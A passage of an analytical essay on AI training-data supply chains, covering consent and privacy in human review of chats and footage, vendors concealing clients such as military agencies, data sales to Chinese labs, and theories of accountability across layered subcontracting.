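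OpenAI's main defence is redaction. Contractors do not see usernames, and a model called Privacy Filter removes personal details from conversations before contractors read them, though OpenAI acknowledges that the model can miss unusual identifiers. Redaction reduces the risk that a contractor will recognise someone, but it doesn't establish that the person agreed. A woman who confides in ChatGPT about her marriage may object to a stranger reading the conversation even if every name is removed. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Europe's highest court took a similar view of the duty to inform people, ruling in 2025 that it applies when a company collects the data, whether or not a later recipient could identify anyone.

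When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats, OpenAI did not respond until after the story came out, when it pointed to a help page. Users would have had trouble finding the answer themselves. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six AI developers, found that OpenAI governed its use of chats through at least six separate policies. All six developers trained on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not.

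OpenAI gives users a setting to keep their chats out of training. Users who find it can choose whether their chats are used for that purpose, but it doesn't make clear who will read everyone else's. Google tells Gemini users plainly that humans review some saved chats, and Anthropic says it uses human review only for users who turn on its training setting. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. It could easily add an explicit warning about human review, although more people might then opt out.

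### Consent on someone else's behalf

The data often includes people other than the person who agreed to its collection. A Roomba tester signed for everyone at home, including guests and children. iRobot told testers to remove anything sensitive, "including children", from any space where the robot operated, according to extracts from the original investigation published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This instruction would have been hard to follow for long, because the testers ran their vacuums several times a week for weeks and the machines moved around the house on their own.

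Workers can also film other people's homes. Laotai, the trader in robot training data, supplies headsets to housekeeping firms, and a cleaner wearing one may record a customer's kitchen and the family photographs on the fridge. She can agree to the recording of her own hands but has no authority to agree for the family. The company that buys the video cannot tell from the footage whether anyone asked the family.

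Meta's glasses raise the same problem in public places. On August 31, 2026, the lawyers in the California case expanded it to cover people who had never worn the glasses but had been recorded by wearers without knowing it. In September, The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026) reported that more than 70 people were suing. In November, Germany's federation of consumer organisations said it would sue Meta and the makers of Ray-Ban because the glasses can record people unnoticed, according to Jamaica Observer's *Ray-Ban, Meta face legal action over smart glasses’ discreet recording capabilities* (2026).

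Meta points out that a light on the glasses comes on when the camera is recording. The light may show bystanders that someone is filming, as the sticker on iRobot's test machines did. The plaintiffs argue in their amended complaint that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed cannot have agreed to workers overseas inspecting the footage, because Meta has made no effort to tell bystanders that this may happen. Their argument about consent seems right, though the court has not yet decided whether Meta broke any law.

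A company could not collect a signature from everyone on a busy street, but it could blur faces before any worker sees the footage, or discard clips that show bystanders. These measures have to work reliably, and the original complaint alleges that some Sama workers saw identifiable faces despite Meta's efforts to anonymise the recordings. A company that needs footage of homes could rent flats and hire people to act in them, so that it can ask everyone who appears for consent.

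#### Documents from a former employer

The same problem arises with the samples of office work that labs buy. Suppose a vendor asks an accountant for a complicated budget spreadsheet. She can spend a day inventing one, or upload the one she made in her last job. Her old employer probably owns that file, and it may list the salaries of forty colleagues. The accountant can license her own work, but she cannot give permission on behalf of her employer or her colleagues.

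The vendor can ask a contractor to confirm that she has the right to share a file. This lets the vendor blame her later if she doesn't, but the vendor can't tell from her answer whether it is true. Removing her employer's name from the file would partly protect the employer, but would also make it harder for the lab to notice that the file came from a real business. A reviewer who asks for realistic material may be rewarding contractors who copy it from their employers.

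Plaintiffs have accused Mercor of using material of this kind. The Wall Street Journal article *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that Mercor faced at least seven class-action suits within weeks of a data breach. Most of the allegations it lists concern the contractors' own information, but the plaintiffs also say Mercor trained clients' models on materials "potentially owned by other companies". Mercor says it strongly disputes the suits' "speculative claims" and will present the facts in court.

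This allegation is weak so far because it is qualified with "potentially" and identifies neither the owner of a document nor the model trained on it. In its equally general denial, Mercor addresses all the suits at once and does not describe how it checks what its contractors upload. To settle the point, someone would have to match particular files to their owners and then to a client's training data.

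### Whether a withdrawal can reach the data

Someone who withdraws her consent will usually contact the company she knows, such as the recruiter who paid her. For her request to reach a copy three tiers away, the recruiter must know which recordings are hers, and each company must know whom it gave them to and pass the request on. Each company must also delete its own copies. If each of three companies passed on 90% of the requests it received, about 73% of requests would reach the last copy (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A buyer who has secretly resold the recordings has an incentive to ignore the request.

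Withdrawal works better when fewer copies of the data exist. Sama's annotators worked on Meta's own software, and the former worker told Arends that Meta had emptied their work queues by around midnight on the day the Swedish story appeared. This suggests that a company can cut off its annotators within hours if the data stays on its own systems, although emptying a queue does not necessarily delete the footage. iRobot had no such control over the Roomba images once workers had taken screenshots and posted them.

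Even a company that holds the only copy of a person's data may not be free to delete it. OpenAI says that when a user deletes a chat, it disappears from her account at once and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion. But for part of 2025, a court order in The New York Times' lawsuit against the company required it to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. Deleting a chat may also leave behind what others have made from it, such as a contractor's ratings of the replies.

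A trained model is harder to correct than a database. During training, each example slightly changes some of the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, and later examples change them again. No single number holds one person's recording, and deleting the original file doesn't change the model. The lab could retrain the model without that person's data, but it is unlikely to repeat an expensive training run for one person. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust a finished model to reduce the influence of chosen examples, but it is difficult to prove that they remove that influence completely.

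OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* describes a more limited remedy. Users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, and can ask OpenAI to remove verifiable personal data from its models' outputs. Removing data from outputs may be enough for someone whose home address a model has been repeating, but it would not help a man in Atlanta who objects to his face having been used to build a facial recognition system, whatever that system reveals.

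A lab can more realistically promise to leave a person's data out of the next model, if it still knows which items are hers. An honest consent form would give the deadline for keeping her recording out of the current model and say that later requests will apply only to future models.

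## Which clients and uses the data serves

Vendors have to pass names and consent forms up the chain to the lab, and they also have to pass the purpose of the data down to the people who produce it. When the purpose is lost along the way, those people do not know which client wants the data or how that client will use it. A Swahili speaker, for example, may know only that someone will pay for an evening's conversation. She cannot turn down a use she would object to, or tell a neighbour who asks what the recording is for.

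### How vendors hide the client

Projects often have code names so that people can discuss a job without naming the customer. The reading of ChatGPT conversations, for example, was called Project Lily. Non-disclosure agreements discourage workers who identify the client from telling other workers. Vendors may also recruit under a second brand. Scale AI did so with Remotasks, and according to *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, Surge AI has a platform called Data Annotation Tech.

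Some workers do not know who manages them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, interviewed a Somali refugee who had worked for Appen and never saw his project manager's real name. He appears under the pseudonym Ismail in *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), which the Pulitzer Center republished.

Ismail's tasks gave him few clues about what the work was for. He transcribed Somali audio in short, unconnected clips. One might be of someone talking in a market, and the next of someone complaining about security in the city. He and his friends used to ask each other what the purpose was. Short clips are easier for vendors to share out and check, so small tasks are not evidence of deliberate concealment.

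Sometimes nobody knows yet what the data will be used for. Appen built up a catalogue of text and speech datasets that it sold to software developers. A vendor that records speech for its catalogue before it has a buyer cannot name the client, even if a worker asks.

### Appen's military contracts

The Bureau's reporters saw contracts worth $17 million that American military agencies awarded to Appen for language projects between 2005 and 2020. Three subcontracts from 2015 to 2017, worth $287,500 together, were for language data for a "tactical language interpreter". One mentions the Rivet Joint, a spy plane that intercepts communications from up to 150 miles away. The Rivet Joint work came to $145,000, less than 1% of the $17 million.

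Two other contracts mention Somali. Under one, Appen sold a database of telephone conversations and transcripts for building speech recognition systems. The other was for an Air Force research project on "speech and audio exploitation technologies". Former managers said that sanctions made it too hard to pay people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. Ismail worked from Kakuma, a refugee camp in north-west Kenya, at various times between 2015 and 2018.

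All nine former managers the reporters interviewed said Appen closely guarded the details of its military projects. One, identified by the pseudonym Will, had run teams of Somali workers. He knew that some projects were for military agencies and understood their technical aims, but he did not always know why the client needed the data. On one project he felt he was "part of a war somewhere" and could not get more answers.

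The contracts are good evidence that Appen sold language data to the American military, and the interviews are good evidence that it told workers very little. But the reporters could not show that any particular worker's task was for a military client. The material Ismail remembered, news reports and public meetings, does not obviously match a database of telephone calls. The reporters also could not establish whether the Rivet Joint's crews used Appen's data to process intercepted speech, to test equipment or to train. Appen did not respond to the reporters. Most of the military units that received freedom of information requests did not reply or found no records, and one sent 720 fully blacked-out pages.

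Later accounts were less cautious. Kauffman (2026), in *Done Data Work?*, writes that the investigation revealed that countless workers had unknowingly worked for the American military, but the reporters wrote only that workers may have done so.

### Satellite images and faces

Kauffman's experience shows how the purpose of familiar work can change. In late 2016, she began labelling images on Mechanical Turk for a client called GeoHIVE. At first she looked for nesting cranes, whales and Galápagos tortoises, which she enjoyed because she had studied geology. Several years later, she came across a task that involved marking border crossings in a desert, with footpaths and lone tyre tracks as examples. It paid 25 to 65 cents for a set of 10 to 15 images. She did a few, suspected that someone would use the labels to catch people, and stopped.

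She and other workers only then looked into GeoHIVE and found that it belonged to Maxar, a satellite company with contracts from the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense. The client's name had been visible all along, but she could not tell from it who owned GeoHIVE or who its customers were. She has no proof that either department received her labels, and accepts that the project may have been a good one.

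The Bureau had earlier investigated Toloka, a crowdwork platform that the Russian company Yandex created, and found that its workers had helped train Russian facial recognition systems. A worker who compares pairs of faces can easily guess that she is training facial recognition, but not whether the system will unlock phones or help the police find people who attended a protest.

### Vendors with rival clients

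A vendor that sells to several labs may know more about each lab's plans than the labs know about one another. Citing Reuters, Buteau reports in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that Google broke with Scale AI because it worried such knowledge would leak to Meta. Mercor's main customers are also rivals.

In 2026 a dispute began over American vendors that also sell to Chinese labs. On August 30 the New York Post named Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, some of which had American government contracts. According to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said that vendors who want American government contracts should not help companies on a Pentagon list develop AI. None of the four responded to the Post. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026), interpreted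 the pressure as a sign of American anxiety.

On November 11 an investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk named these four vendors and five others: Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that the work and the evidence varied by company. ChinaTalk had seen data indicating that Mercor sold environments to Alibaba for training models to write software. Forbes had earlier described messages that suggested an Alibaba employee had made purchases from Mercor, but did not establish what was bought.

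Other evidence about clients is weaker. Mercor published a guide in September describing how its specialists wrote 1,928 tasks to train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's model. After training, the model solved 27% of a separate set of 480 tasks on the first attempt, up from 16%. But Alibaba lets anyone download Qwen, so Mercor could have trained it without selling Alibaba anything.

Forbes also reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The figure came from two entrepreneurs, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Nobody has published accounts to support it.

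In December the dispute spread to the vendors. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Kulikova, 2026) relays a Forbes report that the founders of two competitors, Scale AI and Micro1, had criticised Mercor's sales to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had such clients but said they brought in less than 1% of its revenue. He denied that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

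The earlier reports put China's share of Mercor's revenue at about 2% in the second quarter. Both figures could be right, since they may cover different periods. According to 茄子, Mercor was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year in June. A 1% to 2% share of that would be $20 million to $40 million, or 4% to 8% of the $500 million estimate. If these numbers are roughly correct, most of the Chinese spending goes to other vendors. Mercor's share may grow, however. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia and wants more clients there, including Chinese developers.

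Revenue is also a poor measure of how much a sale helps the buyer. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), an opinion article that calls for a ban on these sales, states that an exclusive environment costs four to five times as much as one the vendor may sell to others. If a lab would pay $1 million for exclusive use, a buyer without exclusive rights could get the same product for $200,000 to $250,000. The vendor would then need four or five customers to earn as much, which gives it a reason to look for them in China.

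Whether an American lab has a grievance depends on what the vendor sold. A vendor that sells Alibaba an environment it built exclusively for OpenAI has broken its promise to OpenAI. If the vendor instead builds a new environment for Alibaba with skills it learned from OpenAI's orders, OpenAI may lose some of its advantage, but it would struggle to write a contract that stops a vendor from using its experience.

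Workers are even less able to follow these sales. A lawyer who writes tasks for a code-named project may not know whether the tasks will train a model in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Appen, which sold Somali speech data to the American military, also works for Chinese labs, as Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*.

### Why workers might have a right to know

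Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labellers Association in Kenya, told the Bureau that companies should tell workers whom they are working for and why. Otherwise, she said, a worker may find out later that her work put other people in danger, and go on blaming herself.

Her case depends on the idea that people may refuse work they believe is wrong, even if it is legal. Some of Appen's managers knew that they were working for military agencies. Steelworkers also don't learn whether their steel will go into tractors or tanks, but their managers often don't know either. It seems reasonable to expect an employer to share what it knows about how the work will be used, but less reasonable to expect it to trace every later sale.

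A single transcriber hardly changes how well a system recognises Somali, and the vendor would soon replace her if she left. This is a good objection to giving her a say if she hopes to stop the project, but many people also care about their own part in something, whatever others do. American forces have fought in Somalia since at least 2007 and killed between 93 and 170 civilians there, by the monitoring group Airwars' count. A Somali refugee might not want to help those forces even if his neighbour in the camp would take the job.

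Workers can't always tell what their work is for, which gives vendors more need to tell them. Kauffman became suspicious because it was clear from the border task what it was meant to find. Ismail spent longer wondering about his work but couldn't work out its purpose, because transcribing a public meeting looks the same whoever ordered it.

The main disagreement is about the harm disclosure could do. Few people would defend keeping workers ignorant for its own sake, but labs and governments sometimes have good reasons for secrecy.

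### The case for secrecy

Dagher says labs run experiments to find out what a model still cannot do, then order data to fill the gaps. These orders contain trade secrets, because they reveal the model's weaknesses and hint at what the next version will do better. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, an earlier article about the breach at Mercor, treats such specialised data as part of America's lead in AI. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, warns that foreign investors in American vendors could gain access to valuable data and intellectual property.

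Workers see the tasks, but withholding the client's name makes what they see less useful to a rival. A contractor who reports that somebody wants difficult tax problems reveals much less than one who reports that Anthropic does. Some vendors have tens of thousands of contractors, so a lab can reasonably assume that a few will talk.

Military clients may have security rules that forbid a vendor from describing a project. Kauffman, who wants more disclosure, accepts that some work is classified. But classification cannot justify complete silence about every military contract, since the reporters obtained documents naming Appen and the Somali language.

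Secrecy also makes it harder to target a particular client with bad data. If a vendor has twenty similar projects under code names and an attacker can join only one, he has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the one that supplies the lab he wants to harm. This protection disappears if he doesn't mind which lab he harms, or if he can recognise the client. Sama's annotators worked on Meta's own software, and Dias identified clients by reading workers' chat groups. An attacker could identify a client in the same ways, so a code name may delay him but should not be a lab's main defence.

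A worker who learns that she is helping an army might also stay and do the job badly on purpose. She has less reason to do so if she can leave the project without losing other work.

Secrecy can also make it harder for governments to restrict data sales. Dagher suggests that if the United States banned these sales to Chinese labs, vendors' contractors could help enforce the ban, because existing law pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in such cases. But a contractor who knows only a code name would not know that an illegal sale had taken place, so she could not report it.

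### Telling workers the category of use

A vendor could tell workers what kind of use a project serves, without naming the client, and let them refuse the work. Kauffman proposes a simple version in which platforms add a checkbox for people who do not want to work on weapons or surveillance. Platforms already ask workers which devices they own and what music they like, and use the answers to decide which tasks to show them.

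A worker learns even less from the box than from a label on each project, because ticking it hides the tasks she has ruled out. She could still find out which tasks it hides by ticking and unticking it, but the platform could prevent this by letting workers change their answer only every few months.

The table applies a category label to the cases above. The labels are hypothetical.

| Work | Possible label | What the worker could decide | What she still would not know |
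|---|---|---|---|
| Somali speech for Appen | Speech recognition for a military client | Whether to work for any army | Whether the army wants it for translation or targeting |
| GeoHIVE's images | Mapping, with security agencies among the customers | Whether to accept that risk before starting | Which images show wildlife surveys and which show policing |
| Faces on Toloka | Facial recognition for public surveillance | Whether to help build such a system | Which government will use it |
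| Mercor's environments | Training a general-purpose AI model | Very little | Which lab will use it, in which country and for what |

Labels describing how data will be used work best when the data has one foreseeable use. A general-purpose model may help one customer write school lessons and another analyse intelligence, so the label for its training data has to be vague. Adding the client's country would help workers who object to American or Chinese labs in particular. It would also reveal more about the client, though the label "China" would still fit at least six large labs.

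Catalogue data needs a different rule, because the buyer may appear years after the recording. The vendor could warn workers that it may sell to anyone, including armies, or it could promise to exclude certain uses and write the exclusion into each sale. The vendor can keep that promise only to the extent that it controls resale, and Laotai, the trader in robot training data, found that he could not control it.

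A vendor also has to know how the data will be used before it can describe that use. Dagher wants American vendors to establish who owns each customer and what model the data will train before making a sale. His aim is to keep data from Chinese labs, but the answers would also give a vendor most of the information it needs to label its projects. Will's managers at Appen could then have answered him, or at least told him which part was classified.

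A right to refuse does little for people who cannot afford to lose the work. Kauffman was ill and describes Mechanical Turk as her only option when she began. Ismail lived in a remote refugee camp and thought the pay was good. A platform could also quietly penalize workers who tick the box by offering them fewer tasks of every kind. Workers could not easily detect this, but an auditor with access to the platform's records could compare the tasks they were offered with those offered to similar workers who left the box empty.

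## Why responsibility is hard to assign

In a vendor chain, it is often unclear who should answer for a problem, even when everyone involved tells the truth. A worker whose platform penalised her for refusing military work would face this difficulty when trying to hold someone responsible, and so would a lab that had paid for padded answers.

### What accountability means

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum, which might be a court, a regulator or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A satisfied forum may do nothing, but consequences have to be possible, or the actor is only providing information. The consequences can also come from someone other than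 the forum. For example, an ombudsman usually can't enforce a recommendation, but can expose a failure that a parliament then acts on.

Atlanta's questions to Google about the face scans fit most of this definition, because Google's executives replied and the company had a reputation to lose. But Google could not explain the workers' conduct until it had investigated Randstad.

Accountability is easy to confuse with causal responsibility, legal liability and transparency. Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if their actions helped bring it about. The students who wrote low-effort answers for the Beijing order helped spoil it, but the lab doesn't know their names and can't ask them anything.

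Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. A company can meet that duty without explaining itself, for example by settling a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often equate responsibility with liability, and then overlook the duty to answer for one's actions.

Transparency means making information available, so a lab that published a list of its vendors would be more transparent. It would be accountable for the list only if someone could question the lab and do something about a bad answer.

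### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He rejected the usual solutions of holding the person at the top responsible or holding everyone responsible collectively. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and did so knowingly and freely.

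*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) examines the excuses that people who fail this test tend to offer. One is that somebody else would have done the same. The subcontractor in the Beijing order could say that if he had turned down 30 yuan an item, another firm would have taken it. He may well be right, but the other firms could all say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is a better excuse, but Thompson accepts it only from someone who neither chose to stay ignorant nor neglected a duty to find out. Failing to foresee a particular mistake does not excuse a manager who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

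Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. It may be impossible to name the person responsible for "bad training data", but somebody at the Beijing lab agreed to pay 50 yuan for a legal answer, and somebody decided how the reviewers would choose which answers to check.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), she counted it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating software bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software while refusing liability for it. A lab does something similar to the last of these if it treats a dataset as its property but refers every complaint about how the data was collected to the vendor.

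Thompson wrote about government officials, whom a parliament can usually summon. In a supply chain, the people involved work for different companies. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that most proposals for making AI accountable still assume one organisation produces a system, when several companies now produce it together and each controls only its own part. The lab that wants Swahili recordings has no contract with the recruiter in Tanzania and can't order her to hand over her files.

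### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a party can't see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but may know nothing about the rest of the chain. Most of their examples concern businesses that rent AI models over the internet, but the idea also applies to data vendor chains. The lab knows its tier-one vendor and may have heard of the subcontractor, the Swahili speaker knows the recruiter, and nobody in the chain deals with both the lab and the speaker.

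A company can also benefit from not knowing who else is in the chain. Cobbe and colleagues note that European Union law gives people a right to learn who has received their personal data, but lets a company that doesn't know describe the recipients by category instead. A company with poor records can therefore give a vaguer answer than one with good records. But the EU's highest court has held that a company can share responsibility for personal data it never had access to, if it influenced how others used the data. A European regulator might therefore reject a lab's claim that it has no duties towards speakers because it received identification codes instead of their names.

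### How engineers pass responsibility along

Responsibility can also go unclaimed because the people doing the work think it belongs to someone else. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought another team or company should deal with it.

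Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Working this way saves much effort, but engineers also learn from it to treat anything outside their own part as someone else's concern.

One interviewee compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipes for gun barrels. Another, who had assembled a translation demo from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the framework he had built on, and said final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the system. A technical lead at a firm with military customers, who worked much closer to the final use, was relieved that programme managers kept him out of conversations with those customers.

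Two of the interviews concern data directly. A student building software to detect cancer did not know how the X-ray machines had produced his images, so he couldn't judge the limits of his dataset. An engineer was working on a project that the client called "object tracking." In the client's videos, she saw garment workers who were there from six in the morning until nine at night, and she worried that the system would report them for taking a break. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. She might never have objected if a vendor had sent her only the finished labels.

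The interviews show how some engineers reason, but not how common that reasoning is among people who buy data. The sample was small, Widder and Nafus found some participants through existing contacts, and most participants talked about software. The interviewees took more responsibility when they expected consequences. One said his company had cancelled a contract after the press reported a customer's unethical use of its software. He thought it did so because of the damage to its reputation and profits.

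### The argument against long chains

These observations can be combined into an argument that vendor chains destroy accountability:

1. Each party in the chain sees only the parties it deals with directly.
2. Records about the data weaken at each hand-off.
3. No party therefore holds enough information to answer for the data.
4. Accountability for the data is therefore lost.

The first premise is often true, but a buyer can see further if it wants to. The Sama worker who spoke to Arends said that Meta's own tracking system recorded everything from bathroom breaks to daily productivity. A company that can monitor a vendor's individual annotators this closely can also record who labelled which image.

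Suppose, for illustration, that a recording passes through four hand-offs and that each preserves the full record 80% of the time. If the hand-offs fail independently of one another, about 41% of recordings (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) will reach the lab with a full record.

Suppose a set of recordings passes through four hand-offs, and each hand-off loses the records for a fifth of them. The share of recordings whose records survive could range from 20%, if each hand-off loses a different fifth, to 80%, if all four lose the same fifth, perhaps because one recruiter's paperwork was poor from the start. If the losses are independent, about 41% survive. A lab can improve the result by shortening the chain or by tightening each hand-off. With independent losses, two hand-offs at 80% would preserve 64% of the records, and four at 95% would preserve 81%.

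A record that never reached the lab may still exist, perhaps as a signed form in the recruiter's desk. The lab could look for it by asking each company in turn. But if each of the four companies has an 80% chance of still being in business and willing to help, the chance that all four can and will help is again 41%.

The third premise has support from the hiring software industry. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) explain that an employer may combine a CV reader from one vendor with a ranking tool from another. The employer is legally responsible for discrimination but can't inspect either product. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of such tools, but vendors can refuse to take part on trade secret grounds. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research finding that only 5% of employers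 had posted the required reports.

They also make the stronger claim that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated, because bias can arise from how the parts interact. This applies to data vendors when a model misbehaves and several suppliers' datasets may have contributed. It applies much less to provenance. Whether the Swahili speaker's neighbour agreed to the recording doesn't depend on what any other vendor sold the lab. An investigator could settle it by collecting what each company knows, but in most of these cases nobody has done so.

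The last step is the weakest because it assumes that a party that cannot answer doesn't have to. Under Bovens's definition, an actor that has a duty to explain but no explanation has failed in that duty, and the forum can judge the failure. A taxpayer who has lost her receipts, for example, still has to answer to the tax office. Without records, a lab cannot give an explanation, but it can still be obliged to give one and face consequences for failing to.

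### Answering for data the lab knows little about

Thompson's rule about ignorance suggests that a lab should often answer for the data it trains on, even if it knew nothing about how a distant subcontractor behaved. Reporters have described padded deliveries, hidden clients and doubtful consent in this industry for years, so a lab that buys data without asking about these problems is ignoring a known risk. If it also pays too little for honest work, it has helped to create them.

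The rule has limits. A lab might pay a fair price, check a random sample of consent forms and phone some of the people who signed them, and still miss a few forms that the vendor forged. It then seems fair to blame the vendor for the forgery and to judge the lab only on whether its checks were reasonable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), which deals with organisations that use AI systems built by others, proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. By these criteria, a lab that knew little may still deserve a good deal of blame for what it could have prevented, since it chooses the vendor and sets the terms.

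Another option is strict liability, under which a company has to pay for harm whether or not it was at fault. People have already argued for applying it to algorithmic systems because of the problem of many hands, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work. Strict liability would give labs a financial reason to track their suppliers. But a lab could compensate the neighbour and still be unable to tell her who had copies of her voice.

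### Contracts and buying power

A lab's contract can also require its vendor to impose the same terms on every subcontractor. If a subcontractor breaks them, the lab may have a claim against the vendor, but it still has to find out about the breach. Laotai's contracts forbade buyers to resell his recordings, and the buyers resold them anyway. According to Ahmad, laws requiring companies to check their supply chains have so far covered only direct suppliers, so they don't reach subcontractors.

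Large buyers have financial leverage over vendors as well as contracts. Silva found that a single client sometimes accounts for 14% to 48% of a data vendor's revenue. TELUS has told investors that losing major contracts is a serious risk. A vendor that stands to lose nearly half its income will probably produce records if its client insists. Similarly, Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that outsourcing firms can improve working conditions when clients demand it.

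Appen's work for Google shows how much can depend on the client. American workers training Google's AI through Appen complained about their pay and organised with the Alphabet Workers Union, and their wages rose from $10 to $14.50 an hour. About a year later, Google ended the contract, saying it wanted to be more efficient. The timing alone doesn't prove that the raise was the reason. Whatever the reason, Appen could not continue the project without Google.

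But clients also use this power to push prices down, as TELUS warned they might, and keeping records costs money. A lab that demands better records at a lower price may get forms that someone filled in afterwards. The lab also has less influence over companies further down the chain. A recruiter three tiers away may never have heard of the lab, and loses nothing if the lab changes vendors.

Vendors can also end the relationship, as Cognizant, a large outsourcing firm, did in 2020 when it stopped moderating content for Meta despite the substantial cost of leaving. It left partly because of bad publicity about conditions at its centre in Arizona. According to Ahmad, Cognizant also saw no way to move into more valuable work, because Meta controlled so much through its own software. Most of Cognizant's workforce on the project in Hyderabad moved to another big subcontractor. Ahmad writes that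 workers transferred this way typically face the same surveillance and low pay under the new employer. A worker who complained about the software would then be dealing with an employer that hadn't chosen it and perhaps couldn't change it.

### Who employs the workers

The question of who controls the work has reached the courts in Kenya. Members of the African Content Moderators Union have brought cases against Meta over conditions at subcontractors such as Sama. Silva reports that Meta and Google have answered such claims by pointing to their vendors. A 2026 paper by Pidoux and colleagues described legal challenges as ongoing. Five of the paper's authors belong to the union's steering committee. Two of them lost their jobs when Meta's project moved from Sama to Majorel, another outsourcing firm, shortly before their contracts were due to end. They see this as retaliation for their advocacy.

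A similar exchange followed Sama's mass dismissals in April 2026. According to Arends, Meta said Sama was the employer, and Sama said it was complying with Kenyan law. Both statements could be true, and workers could still have no one to complain to.

Much depends on whether a court looks at the contract or at the daily work. Sama hired the staff and logged their attendance. Meta, according to the worker Arends interviewed, provided the software, tracked productivity and could empty the queue of tasks overnight. These facts make Meta look much more like an employer. Cobbe and colleagues explain that the EU's highest court gives the facts more weight than the contract in data protection cases. But those rulings concern a different area of law and don't bind a Kenyan judge.

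Even if Meta won completely on this point, it would still have to answer to its customers, and to the people they filmed, for arranging for annotators to see footage from the customers' glasses, whoever employed those annotators.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI lost Google as a client after Meta announced in June 2025 that it was buying 49% of the company. According to reports that Silva cites, Google had been paying Scale AI $150 million, around 20% of the vendor's income, and other clients also left. A month after the deal, Scale AI announced that it would cut 14% of its workforce, which affected 200 full-time employees and 500 subcontractors.

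Silva sees this as evidence that an investment can quickly lead to workers losing their jobs. Scale AI replied that it remains independent and that nothing links Meta's investment to its contributors' earnings or opportunities. Google reportedly feared leaks to Meta, which supports a link between the deal and the lost revenue. It is less clear how many of the job cuts would have happened anyway.

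The departures may also have made older data harder to trace. A former client that wants to know where a dataset came from has to ask a company it no longer pays, and the employee who ran the project may have left.

It is harder for an investor than for a customer to claim that a vendor's practices don't concern it. Silva found that at least nine other data-work companies had received money from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Google's 2019 investment in Labelbox came with a board seat, and a director can ask how the company keeps its records. Still, Scale AI remains a separate company despite Meta's 49% stake, and Meta could continue to describe it that way if a data worker sued.

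### Deliberate distance or a by-product

Ahmad thinks companies layer their supply chains deliberately, and there is evidence for this beyond the court filings. Cobbe and colleagues point to contracts in which AI service providers disclaim liability, and to companies that place data labelling in countries with weaker privacy and labour protections. Both practices show that companies try to limit their legal risk, but they are weaker evidence that companies add layers for that purpose, because lower wages also make those countries attractive. Internal documents in which managers discussed the choice would be more convincing.

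The specialisation that Cen and colleagues emphasise explains why a lab would hire a vendor that can find Breton speakers, but not the Beijing order, where the middlemen seem to have added little except another margin. Price and profit explain that order better, because each contractor could make money by passing the work to someone cheaper. The lab had no obvious interest in those lower tiers, since middlemen took nearly all of what it paid.

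If labs use vendors to avoid responsibility, the evidence is most likely to be at tier one, where labs choose between hiring people and hiring a company. Even there, the evidence is mixed. Meta denied being an employer in Kenya, but it also bought almost half of a supplier, which it probably would not have done if it cared only about distancing itself from suppliers.

An accountability sink is an arrangement that leaves nobody to hold responsible for a decision. According to the blog post *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, managers create some of these sinks to protect themselves, while others appear simply because an organisation makes decisions on an industrial scale.

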